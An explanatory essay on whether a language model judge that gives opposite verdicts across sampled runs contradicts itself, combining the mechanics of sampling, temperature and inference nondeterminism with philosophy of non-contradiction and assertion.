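# Whether a stochastic language model can contradict itself

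## How a language model gives opposite verdicts to one question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is from the text so far, and another routine picks one. Companies use these models as chatbots and, increasingly, as judges that give verdicts on pieces of text. Because picking a word usually involves chance, a model can give opposite verdicts when asked the same question more than once. We would call this self-contradiction in a person. Whether the term fits a language model depends partly on what a contradiction is and partly on how the opposite verdicts come about.

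Suppose a firm uses a language model to check the replies its staff send to customers. A manager asks whether one reply is acceptable, sending the identical request ten times, each in a new conversation. Seven runs return "acceptable" and three return "unacceptable", though nobody has changed the reply or the model between runs.

One description of the result, which engineers do use, is that the model contradicted itself. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had a judge model compare the same pairs of answers ten times and wrote that, on the pairs with mixed results, the judge "contradicted itself" in roughly one out of three comparisons between runs. Another description is that the model displayed a probability distribution, much as a die shows different faces on different rolls and the faces don't contradict each other. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put this mathematically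 in *Stochastic CHAOS*, where they say that a language model implements a conditional distribution, which gives every possible output a probability once the input is fixed, whereas an ordinary function returns one output per input. On their view, such a model ought to produce varied answers.

### From the question to a sampled reply

Software first cuts the manager's question into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of computation, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that the model's output is a probability distribution over the next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

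Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break the last stage down further. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, so that more of the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and a high temperature flattens it.

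The probabilities a model assigns to the possible continuations of an input are its output distribution, and one answer drawn from that distribution is a sample. The decoder, the routine that picks each token, draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Suppose "acceptable" covers the range from 0 to 0.7 and "unacceptable" covers the range from 0.7 to 1. A draw of 0.41 gives "acceptable", and a draw of 0.83 gives "unacceptable". For a longer reply, the decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the extended text, and this repeats until the reply is complete.

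The draw is the only random step. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the model computes the scores with the same sequence of multiplications and additions each time, and that even the draw is repeatable in principle, since a pseudo-random generator started from the same seed produces the same numbers. Two copies of a model with the same weights, input, arithmetic and seed will return the same verdict. The manager's ten runs differ because each used a different draw.

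### Three things that people call "the model"

In the sentence "the model contradicted itself", "the model" could refer to any of three things. The first is the weights, the numbers that training has fixed, which stay the same through all ten runs. The second is the output distribution for this question, which the weights and the input determine and the temperature then reshapes. The third is the single reply on the manager's screen.

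Each reply delivers one verdict, so no single reply contains a contradiction. The distribution contains both verdicts, each with a probability, but it is a further question whether 0.7 amounts to a degree of belief, or credence, that the customer reply is acceptable. The weights contain no verdict on the customer reply until somebody supplies the question. Anyone who alleges a contradiction therefore has to combine several replies and attribute them to one speaker, and whether two samples have the same speaker is open to dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein note that every new conversation begins with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier prompts, so the run that returned the eighth verdict had no access to the previous seven. Each such isolated run can be called a conversation instance.

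Joshi and colleagues distinguish distributional reproducibility from semantic stability. A system has distributional reproducibility if repeated runs keep approximating the same distribution, and semantic stability if the meaning or practical outcome of the answer stays the same. The manager's judge can split its verdicts 0.7 to 0.3 both this week and next, and so be fully reproducible in distribution, but still lack semantic stability because its verdict can change from run to run. Each of the rival descriptions identifies one of these facts, and so far neither is wrong about how the judge works.

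### The arithmetic of a 0.7 to 0.3 split

Take the simplest version, in which the model answers with one word, each verdict is a single token, and no other token has any appreciable probability. (Real software may split "unacceptable" into two or more tokens. The runs then part ways at the first token that differs, and the reasoning is unchanged.)

Two independent samples disagree if one is "acceptable" and the other "unacceptable", which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Ten samples all agree only if all are "acceptable", with probability 0.7^10 or about 0.028, or all are "unacceptable", with probability 0.3^10, which is negligible. Ten samples therefore include both verdicts with probability of about 0.97, so the manager's mixed result was close to inevitable. The exact split of seven "acceptable" to three "unacceptable" occurs in about 27 per cent of such batches. An evenly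 divided model would produce the same split about 12 per cent of the time, so ten runs are weak evidence for the figure of 0.7, which the example stipulates.

Researchers use "flip rate" for two quantities, so the figures 0.3 and 0.42 are easy to mix up in reports on judge models. Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 21 of 45 pairs, or 0.47, in the manager's batch. The average over many batches approaches 0.42. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, counts the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, which is 0.3 here.

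Temperature changes these two probabilities without changing the model's weights. Their ratio is 7 to 3. Halving the temperature doubles every z_i / T in the formula, which squares the ratio to 49 to 9 and makes the split about 0.845 to 0.155. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the original ratio instead.

| Temperature | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" | Two samples disagree | Both verdicts among ten |
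|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.604 | 0.396 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| As in the example | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Halved | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Likeliest verdict always taken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes greedy decoding, in which the decoder always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling one. The manager would then see "acceptable" all ten times, though the model's weights are unchanged.

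Greedy decoding can stop the opposite verdicts without changing the weights, which makes it somewhat harder to say that the model contradicts itself. If the contradiction lay in the weights, greedy decoding would only hide it. If it lay in the replies, a technician could remove it by changing one setting and restore it by changing the setting back. Human inconsistency rarely works like that. Someone who holds two incompatible opinions still holds both after deciding to voice only the stronger one. But the comparison assumes that a probability of 0.3 on "unacceptable" is something like an opinion, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether it is.

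### Variation at temperature zero

Operators who want greedy decoding usually set the temperature to zero. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and the software takes the top-scoring token instead. Commercial services can still give different answers to the same question at this setting, although greedy decoding should make the answers identical.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering study from September 2025, traces the variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch whose size varies with traffic. When the batch size changes, the software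 adds the same numbers in a different order, which slightly shifts the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, this shift can change which one ranks first.

The Lab requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They then split over his birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". Both can be true, because Queens is part of New York City. Outputs differ much more often than they contradict each other. With routines rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though the routines ran more slowly.

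Rounding is very unlikely to flip the manager's one-word verdict. At temperature 1, a split of 0.7 to 0.3 corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores (the natural logarithm of 7/3). Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how small the gap must be for rounding to change the top token. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 32,640 next-token choices, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, and in all of them the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. In a coarser number format rounding moved the gap more, but by no more than 0.375 in 99.9 per cent of cases. The 0.85 gap is well above both figures, though they come from one small model on one type of chip, and the effect of rounding depends on the model, the hardware and above all the number format.

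They also argue that the disturbance is not random. The machine computes the same result every time for a fixed batch shape, and the result seems random only to the user, who cannot see the other requests. When a verdict changes at temperature zero, the server has calculated two very slightly different distributions and reported the top entry of each, without sampling from either. Opposite verdicts therefore cannot be excused in this case on the ground that the model was only sampling.

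Yet Ayyagari and Yagubyan both found that judge models change their verdicts at temperature zero. Long replies probably explain much of this. A judge that writes out its reasons before the verdict makes hundreds of token choices, any of which may be a near-tie. Hydari and Iqbal observe that once one token differs, every later token has a different context, so the texts can drift apart. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt under greedy decoding in five batch settings. Four produced the same text, and the fifth differed from token 58 onward. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a larger effect in a model that writes long chains of reasoning. Under greedy decoding, its accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across hardware and batch settings with a standard deviation of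 up to 9 per cent, but hardly varied when the computer kept more digits in its calculations.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The decoder samples that reasoning token by token, and the finished reasoning may leave only one verdict possible. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this effect by asking judge models which of two answers was better, with and without a written explanation first, and recording how widely the probabilities spread over the possible verdicts. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without the explanation and 0.002 with it. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, so the size of the effect varies widely between models.

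Where the narrowing is nearly complete, the 0.7 of the example is no longer the probability of any one token. Writing r for a possible course of reasoning, the probability of the verdict is

P("acceptable") = Σ_r P(r) × P("acceptable" | r)

and the sum can come to 0.7 although the last factor is close to 0 or 1 in every term. Seven conversation instances in ten produce reasoning that ends almost certainly in "acceptable", and three produce reasoning that ends almost certainly in "unacceptable". An engineer who inspects the verdict token in any single reply will find a probability near 1 and no trace of the split. To find the 0.7 one has to run the model many times and count whole replies.

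The probabilities of 0.42 and 0.97 still hold after this change, because they depend only on how often each verdict occurs. The temperature figures no longer hold, because temperature now acts on each token of the reasoning, and lowering it can make the less likely verdict more common. For example, suppose the reasoning can open in four ways. One opening has probability 0.3 and always leads to "unacceptable", while the other three have probability 0.233 each and always lead to "acceptable". Halving the temperature raises the share of "unacceptable" verdicts from 0.3 to about 0.36, and greedy decoding raises it to 1 because it always takes the most likely opening.

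Greedy decoding is not an available remedy for some models. According to *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, models that always reason before answering cannot give valid output unless their reasoning is sampled. A firm that uses such a model as a judge can run it several times and take the majority verdict, but no setting makes the model return that verdict on the first run.

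## What the law of non-contradiction forbids

The law of non-contradiction is the principle that a proposition (the content of a declarative sentence) and its negation are never both true. Aristotle gave the classic statement of the law in Book IV (Γ) of the *Metaphysics*, where he wrote about things rather than sentences. He held that an attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. He called this the most certain of all principles and allowed for further qualifications to meet objections.

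Many apparent exceptions to the law disappear once the qualifications are stated. A customer reply can be acceptable in March and unacceptable in April if the firm changes its refund policy in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* gives the example of someone who is a pitcher (a baseball player) and not a pitcher (a jug). Heraclitus, an earlier philosopher whom Aristotle suspected of denying the law, observed that sea water is healthy for fish and unhealthy for people, but it is not both for the same drinker. The encyclopedia's *Contradiction* (2006) follows the scholar Jonathan Barnes in calling the mistake of ignoring such a difference the "Fallacy of the Dropped Qualification".

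### Things, statements and beliefs

Commentators usually find three versions of the law in Book Γ, though they dispute how many there are and which of them Aristotle meant to establish. The version about things is the one given above, and it means that the customer reply cannot be both acceptable and not acceptable. In logical notation it is

¬◇∃x(Fx ∧ ¬Fx)

which reads "it is not possible for there to be something that is F and is not F". The version about truth is that opposite statements are never true together, which modern logicians shorten to ¬(p ∧ ¬p). The version about belief is that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be.

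Nothing a person says can violate either of the first two versions of the law. Suppose a colleague says that the office door was locked at ten, and an hour later says that it was not locked at ten. The door cannot have been both locked and not locked at ten, whatever she says, so at least one of her statements is untrue. The law is our reason for thinking that she has made a mistake.

If "acceptable" and "unacceptable" exclude each other, the law implies that at least three of the ten verdicts in the manager's batch are wrong. The three runs that returned "unacceptable" were wrong if the customer reply is acceptable, and the other seven were wrong if it is unacceptable. The manager can know this without reading the reply. Over many runs, a judge that splits its verdicts 0.7 to 0.3 on one question cannot be right much more than 70 per cent of the time.

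The version about belief is more doubtful, because people often seem to hold inconsistent beliefs. Aristotle argued for it by treating opinions as attributes of the person who holds them. He reasoned that the opinion that p and the opinion that not-p are contrary attributes, and that no subject can have contrary attributes at once, so no person can hold both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Aristotle calls this a bad argument, because it confuses believing not-p with not believing p. Nobody can both have and lack the belief that the customer reply is acceptable, but someone who believes that it is acceptable and also believes that it is not has two beliefs and lacks neither.

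The same entry suggests reading this version as a norm, on which it is irrational to believe that something is so and is not so. A charge of self-contradiction makes more sense as a complaint that someone has broken a norm than as a claim that they have done the impossible. Aristotle noticed that contradictory words are weak evidence of contradictory beliefs. He doubted that Heraclitus believed what he was supposed to have said, since "what a man says he does not necessarily believe". A language model's verdicts are words, and whether any belief lies behind them needs a separate argument.

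### Three ways of not sticking to p

A speaker can assert "p and not-p" in one statement. In the example, a single run would have to return "The reply is acceptable and it is not acceptable", which could not be true of any reply. Aristotle thought that someone who answers a plain question with both "yes" and "no" has said nothing definite, so there is nothing to argue with him about.

More often, a speaker asserts p on one occasion and not-p on another. Each statement could be true by itself, but they can't both be true. The speaker may sincerely reject "p and not-p" if a listener combines them, which is partly why such inconsistencies can go unnoticed for years. The manager's batch can only be of this second kind, since no run returned both verdicts.

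Failing to assert p does not contradict an assertion of p. A run that times out, or returns a request for the customer's original message, gives no verdict on the reply. If seven runs returned "acceptable" and three gave no verdict, the manager would be missing three verdicts, but the other seven would agree. A report that the judge "says 'acceptable' 70 per cent of the time" would fit that batch as well as the real one, so it omits the relevant fact that the other runs in the real batch returned "unacceptable".

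### A consistent description of an inconsistent speaker

The output distribution involves no contradiction. The statement "The probability of 'acceptable' is 0.7 and the probability of 'unacceptable' is 0.3" is consistent, and it is true of the judge in the example. Someone would contradict it by saying that the probability of "acceptable" is 0.4 for the same input at the same temperature.

It also doesn't violate the law to say both that the judge can return "acceptable" and that it can return "unacceptable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contradiction explains that "A priest can marry" and "A priest can (if he wants) not marry" can both be true, whereas "A priest must marry" and "A priest can't marry" cannot. Aristotle wrote that one thing can potentially be two contraries at the same time, though it cannot actually be both. The entry applies this point to Schrödinger's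 cat, the imaginary animal that quantum mechanics seems to make both alive and dead until someone looks. The cat's potential to be in either state does not violate the law; only a cat observed to be both alive and not alive would.

This does not show that the judge avoids contradiction, however, because any speaker who contradicts himself can be described consistently. Suppose a salesman tells one client that a contract is signed and tells another that it is not. A report that he said both things is consistent, but he has still contradicted himself. Likewise, the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 consistently describe the judge, but its verdicts are about the customer reply and may still conflict.

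### Whether "unacceptable" means "not acceptable"

Two statements are contradictories if one of them must be true and the other false, like "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, like "The dog is black" and "The dog is white", which are both false if the dog is brown.

English words that begin with "un-" often behave like contraries. Tessler and Franke (2020), in *Not Unreasonable*, quote a speaker who says "I don't even think I was unhappy, just not happy". If a person can be neither happy nor unhappy, "unhappy" must be stronger than "not happy". Manfred Krifka argued that "unhappy" literally means "not happy" and that listeners infer the rest, while Laurence Horn held that the stronger meaning belongs to the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours Horn's view and contrasts "non-professional",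 which classifies a person, with "unprofessional", which criticises him. Words with "un-" tend to be contraries when they evaluate something and allow for degrees, as "unacceptable" does.

Surveys that use the two words give some support to this. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports a survey in 25 countries that asked whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. On gambling, 25 per cent of Australians chose "acceptable", 33 per cent chose "unacceptable" and 43 per cent chose "not a moral issue" (figures are rounded). Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) also lists "Depends on situation", which respondents in some countries volunteered, in effect asking for one of Aristotle's qualifications. The 43 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because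 many of these Australians might have chosen "acceptable" if the survey had offered only two answers. Pew counts them among those who expressed no moral qualms about gambling.

Customer replies can fall in between as well. One might be accurate but so curt that a supervisor would hesitate either to pass it or to send it back. The possible cases are these:

| The customer reply is | "Acceptable" | "Not acceptable" | "Unacceptable" |
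|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | True | False | False |
| In between | False | True | False |
| Too poor to send | False | True | True |

"Acceptable" and "unacceptable" are not both true in any row. Anything unacceptable is also not acceptable, so if both verdicts were true, the reply would be acceptable and not acceptable, which the law rules out. Aristotle extended the law from contradictories to contraries by a similar step, arguing that one of two contraries always involves a denial. The manager can therefore know that the two verdicts conflict without settling the dispute between Krifka and Horn.

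The dispute affects how many of the verdicts could be wrong. If the verdicts are contradictories, either the seven runs or the three are right. If they are contraries, all ten may be wrong, as they would be for the curt reply. They may also all be wrong if the manager forgot to attach the reply. Aristotle similarly said in another work that "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false if there is no Socrates. Some later philosophers, including P. F. Strawson, would say that such statements are neither true nor false, but on either account none of the verdicts would be true.

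The firm could make the verdicts contradictories by instructing the judge to count every reply that falls short of "acceptable" as "unacceptable". Without that instruction, restricting the judge to two words only stops it from reporting that a reply is in between, and some of the variation between runs might come from such replies.

### Two runs with different moral standards

Now suppose the judge writes out its reasoning, and the customer reply tells a grieving woman that the firm took her late father's complaint seriously, when nobody had read it. In one run, the judge reasons that the falsehood comforts her and harms nobody, and returns "acceptable". In another, it reasons that a firm must not lie to its customers, and returns "unacceptable". One could argue that both runs are right, because the reply is acceptable in one respect and unacceptable in another.

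That would be correct if the runs' conclusions had been "acceptable as far as her feelings go" and "unacceptable as far as honesty goes". Aristotle allowed contraries to belong to one subject "in particular relations", and those two conclusions can both be true. But the manager asked whether the reply was acceptable, and each run gave an unqualified answer. The standard was a reason for the verdict, not part of it. If one doctor recommends an operation because it would prolong the patient's life, and another advises against it because the recovery would be miserable, the patient has received conflicting advice, even though both reasons may be true.

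Philosophers use the term parameterisation for the general technique of resolving an apparent contradiction by finding a respect in which each half is true. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) gives the example that elephants are big and not big, because they are big for land animals and not big beside planets. According to the entry, this is sometimes the best reading, but it needs an independent justification each time. In the judge's case, the justification would have to come from the text of the reply or from the instructions. A reply such as "judged only by its effect on the customer, this is acceptable" states its qualification. A one-word verdict includes no such text, so anyone who attributes a private standard to it is guessing.

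A defender of the judge could say that context often supplies an unstated qualification. "It is raining" can be true in Seattle and false in Palo Alto at the same moment, because the speaker means the local weather. Some moral relativists think that a moral verdict depends on a standard in roughly this way. But the manager sent the identical request to the same weights each time, and only the random draws differed, so context could not have supplied one standard to the seven runs and another to the three. A relativist could still cite the reasoning in any run where the model adopted a standard, but would have very little evidence of one where the model gave only a one-word verdict.

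Qualifying every verdict until the conflict disappears also creates a problem. Aristotle said that people who hold all appearances to be true must specify to whom, when and in what way each thing appears, and he objected that this makes everything relative. If every difference of opinion were a difference of standard, two auditors could never disagree about a customer reply, since each would only be reporting how it looked by his own standard. The manager can avoid most of this difficulty by naming a standard in the request, such as the firm's policy on honesty, because opposite verdicts under one standard are opposed in the same respect.

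Even if the two runs applied different standards, and so did not contradict each other, the manager would have reason to complain, because whether a staff member's work passed would depend on which standard the random draw selected. Such arbitrary treatment would also be a fault in a human inspector, but it is a different fault from contradiction.

### If moral verdicts are not true or false

The argument so far has assumed that a verdict states something true or false. Expressivists in moral philosophy deny this for moral judgements. In the simplest version of their view, "That reply is unacceptable" expresses disapproval of the reply, much as a groan would, and attributes no property to it. The version of the law that says contradictory statements cannot both be true then excludes nothing, because neither verdict could be true.

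Expressivists still need to explain why "acceptable" and "unacceptable" clash, and they usually say that the attitudes these words express conflict. Nobody can act on both approval and disapproval of sending the customer reply. "Send it" and "Don't send it" conflict in the same way, although neither instruction is true or false. A person can consistently like a reply for its warmth and dislike it for its length, so the approval in question has to be closer to a decision about what to do. Expressivists also need to distinguish disapproving of a reply from not approving of it, just as asserting not-p differs from failing to assert p, because someone who doesn't approve of a reply may have no attitude to it.

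Many expressivists have moved closer to ordinary usage. They allow us to call a moral judgement true, but hold that "It is true that the reply is unacceptable" adds nothing to "The reply is unacceptable". On this view the law applies to moral verdicts in its usual form, and the manager's two verdicts are still incompatible. The simpler view explains the incompatibility differently, and it makes the model harder to accuse of contradicting itself, because the accuser would have to show that the model has attitudes for its verdicts to express. Neither view affects non-moral verdicts. A judge can also give opposite verdicts on a question of fact, such as whether a reply states the firm's refund period correctly.

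### Believing that some contradictions are true

A few philosophers reject the law. They hold dialetheism, the view that some sentences are true and have true negations, whose best-known defender is Graham Priest. The leading example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, because its content is that it is false. If it is false, then its content is correct, so it is true. So if every sentence is true or false, the liar sentence is both.

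The traditional reply is that a single true contradiction would make everything true, because in classical logic any conclusion follows from p and not-p. Dialetheists answer by adopting a paraconsistent logic, in which this inference fails. They can then accept that the liar sentence is both true and false without accepting that Brisbane both is and is not in Australia, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dialetheism. Each alleged contradiction needs its own evidence. Priest says he has no general test for identifying true contradictions, just as other people have no general test for identifying truths.

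A dialetheist might find such evidence in the firm's rules, but the manager's runs don't supply it. The entry mentions inconsistent laws as a possible source of true contradictions: if one law recognises a marriage at sea and another of equal rank does not, the same man may be both married and not married. Similarly, two equally binding rules of the firm might make the same reply both acceptable and not acceptable. The correct verdict would then be "both", and a good judge would return it every time. None of the manager's runs returned "both" or reported a conflict in the rules. A 0.7 to 0.3 split is no evidence that the reply has both properties, since a judge that was guessing could produce the same split on a plainly acceptable reply.

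### Four conditions for self-contradiction

Under the law of non-contradiction, certain propositions cannot be true together, whoever asserts them. A charge of self-contradiction must also attribute those propositions to the same speaker, which requires four conditions.

A contradiction requires incompatible contents, meaning contents that cannot both be true. Contraries meet this requirement, even though both can be false. A real difference in time or respect removes the incompatibility. On the simpler form of expressivism, the requirement would instead be attitudes that nobody could act on together.

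Someone must also assert or believe the contents. An actor who says "The king is dead" on Monday and "The king lives" on Tuesday has asserted neither. Whether a sampled verdict is an assertion depends on what assertion requires.

A speaker contradicts itself only if it makes both of the conflicting assertions. If two inspectors give opposite verdicts on the same customer reply, they contradict each other, but neither contradicts himself. It is disputable whether ten runs of one model are more like one inspector asked ten times or ten inspectors with the same training.

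Finally, the subject must not have withdrawn either claim. An inspector who passes a reply in the morning, rereads it after lunch and says "I was wrong, it is unacceptable" has changed his mind. If he instead calls it unacceptable without withdrawing his first verdict, he has contradicted himself, even if he never notices.

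## Whether a sampled verdict is an assertion

The manager's ten runs returned incompatible verdicts, which amount to self-contradiction only if someone has asserted or believes them. To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. Assertion is a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like promising, asking or warning. A supervisor who tells an employee "Your reply is acceptable" asserts it, but she asserts nothing if she reads the same sentence from a card to test a microphone. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model ever asserts anything, and much of the disagreement concerns what commitments a speaker takes on by asserting something.

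### What an asserter takes on

Around 1900, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting a proposition to signing a contract. If the proposition is false, the speaker becomes "liable to the penalties of the social law" unless he has a good excuse. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) starts from this idea and adds that the penalties follow no written code. Listeners may blame the speaker or stop relying on what he tells them.

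In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian logician Charles Hamblin assigned each party to a conversation a commitment store, a record of the statements that the party has to stand by. Asserting a statement adds it to the store, and withdrawing the statement removes it. The store need not match the speaker's beliefs, because a lie commits the speaker as much as a sincere statement does. On this account, a speaker contradicts himself when his store holds two incompatible statements at once.

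In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom distinguished commitment from entitlement. Someone who asserts a claim commits himself to it and also claims to be entitled to it, that is, to have the right to hold it because of reasons. For Brandom, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. So a person can be committed to both "The reply is acceptable" and "The reply is unacceptable", much as he can promise the same evening to two hosts, but he can't be entitled to both.

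Marsili divides commitment into two responsibilities. Accountability means that others may criticise the speaker if the proposition is false. Discursive responsibility means that the speaker must answer legitimate challenges, by showing that the proposition is true or naming someone whose word he relies on, or take it back. A speaker can have either responsibility without the other, and then he has not made an assertion. For example, a dinner guest might say of two absent colleagues "I bet that they are in bed together", knowing that both have innocent reasons for staying away. He deserves criticism, but if somebody asks how he knows, he can answer that he was only guessing. A debater who defends a thesis he openly rejects has to answer challenges, but nobody may blame him if the thesis is false.

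The philosopher Peter Pagin argued that taking on both responsibilities is not enough. Someone who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" accepts them but does not seem to claim that Socrates never existed. Marsili therefore also requires the speaker to present the proposition as true, which means performing an act that counts as correct only if the proposition is true. On the resulting definition, a speaker asserts p if and only if she utters an expression with the content p and thereby presents p as true and takes on both responsibilities for it. The expression can be elliptical, so the one-word answer "acceptable" to the manager's question is long enough to be an assertion.

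Marsili credits Hamblin with the further suggestion that someone who asserts p should not later contradict it blatantly. The definition leaves this duty out because anyone with the two responsibilities already has it. If two statements are incompatible, at least one is false, so a speaker who asserts both is certain to deserve criticism for at least one of them. Any successful defence of one statement also refutes the other, so the speaker has to withdraw at least one.

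### Challenging and withdrawing a verdict

"What makes you think that?" is a fair challenge to a guess as well as to an assertion. But if asked "Is that true?", a guesser can reply that he doesn't know, while someone who has asserted the proposition can't dismiss the question so easily. Marsili uses this difference to tell assertions from weaker speech acts.

The manager could try it by typing "Is that true?" under one of the "acceptable" verdicts. A current chatbot will usually give reasons, or else apologise and change its verdict. But a fluent answer does not prove that the model owed her one. What matters for Marsili is whether she had a right to expect an answer, and that depends partly on how the firm has set up the exchange. If the instructions ask the judge for its best guess, the question is out of place, and the manager has conflicting guesses in front of her. (How confident a speaker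 must be before making a flat assertion is a separate question about degrees of belief.)

An answer would also have to give a reason for the verdict. If the model replied that it gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.7, it would be describing its output distribution, not giving a reason to pass the customer reply. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that automated outputs used in public justification should be backed by warrants that people can challenge, and not by confidence alone. In Brandom's terms, a high probability would not by itself establish entitlement to the verdict.

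A speaker who withdraws a claim no longer has to defend it, but may still be blamed for having made it. A witness who corrects his testimony, for example, may still have to explain why he gave it. If one of the manager's runs retracts its verdict under questioning, the other nine have no record of the retraction. Whether it affects their commitments depends on whether separate runs share one commitment store. None of the original ten runs withdrew an earlier verdict, since none had access to the others.

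On a commitment account, a verdict can be an assertion even if it was sampled at random, because what matters is what listeners are entitled to take from the words. Suppose a witness has no idea whether a door was locked, privately tosses a coin, and tells the court "Yes, it was locked". He has still testified, and the court can hold him to his answer, which he can't excuse as an honest mistake. A game-show host who rolls a die to choose which of two cards to read out doesn't assert what the card says, because everyone present knows what he is doing. A sampled verdict may still fail to be an assertion for another reason, if the model is not the kind of thing that can take on commitments.

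### The argument from sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current language models cannot assert because nobody can sanction them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the detail of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, roughly the job of being true or informative, and the agents it deals with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion.
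2. They can sanction it only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
3. Losing credibility is bad for an entity only if the entity has interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.
4. There is little reason to think that current language models are conscious or care about anything.
5. Current language models therefore cannot assert.

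The manager's judge could pass much of this test. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, a model that has only learned to continue text has no descriptive function, because its outputs only have to be statistically likely. Further training for correct answers may give it one. People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings makes some models sensitive to such assessments. The argument therefore depends on whether the judge has interests.

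To show why interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, but it seems absurd to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. Similarly, the manager can record the judge's errors, retrain it or replace it, but the judge may have no interests that any of this would harm.

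Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer lacks much more than interests. It cannot explain or defend its readings, or switch from reporting to asking or pretending. They think we would be less sure that it asserted nothing if an engineer added these abilities. This is a good reply, because the thermometer lacks so many things that the example cannot show which absence keeps it from asserting anything.

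Requiring that a speaker be open to sanction also raises a difficulty about people with nothing to lose. A dying man who cares nothing for his reputation still makes an assertion when he confesses to a theft. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that they require only a capacity to be sanctioned, which the dying man has because he has interests, even if losing his reputation would not harm those interests. Marsili's accountability requires less, since others must be permitted to criticise the speaker but the criticism need not hurt. The dispute then depends on whether a model itself can appropriately be criticised for a false verdict, or only the people who built and installed it.

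In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) gives a reason to choose the people. Leighton separates norm-sensitivity, the ability to follow and adapt to linguistic norms, from norm-responsibility, the ability to own one's commitments and answer for them. On this view, language models have sophisticated norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility. Confusing the two could let developers and deployers avoid answering for harm their systems cause. A firm that had chosen to rely on single samples would be making this kind of excuse if it told an aggrieved employee, "The judge contradicted itself."

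### Assertion by degrees

Some philosophers have taken much more extreme positions than these. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents, so the judge could in principle assert its verdicts. In an earlier book they suggested that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, deny that a model's outputs have any literal meaning. If they are right, the outputs of the ten runs have no contents that could be incompatible, however the manager interprets them.

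Williams and Bayne look for a middle position. They offer three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. First, at least part of a chatbot's function is to give information, and people would not use chatbots as they do if the outputs were not informative often enough. Second, chatbots appear to do different things with text. Researchers complain of "hallucination" when a model presents a falsehood as fact, but nobody complains about false sentences in a story that a user requested. This contrast makes sense only if some outputs present their contents as true. Third, chatbots defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid immediately contradicting them, and retract them when shown to be wrong.

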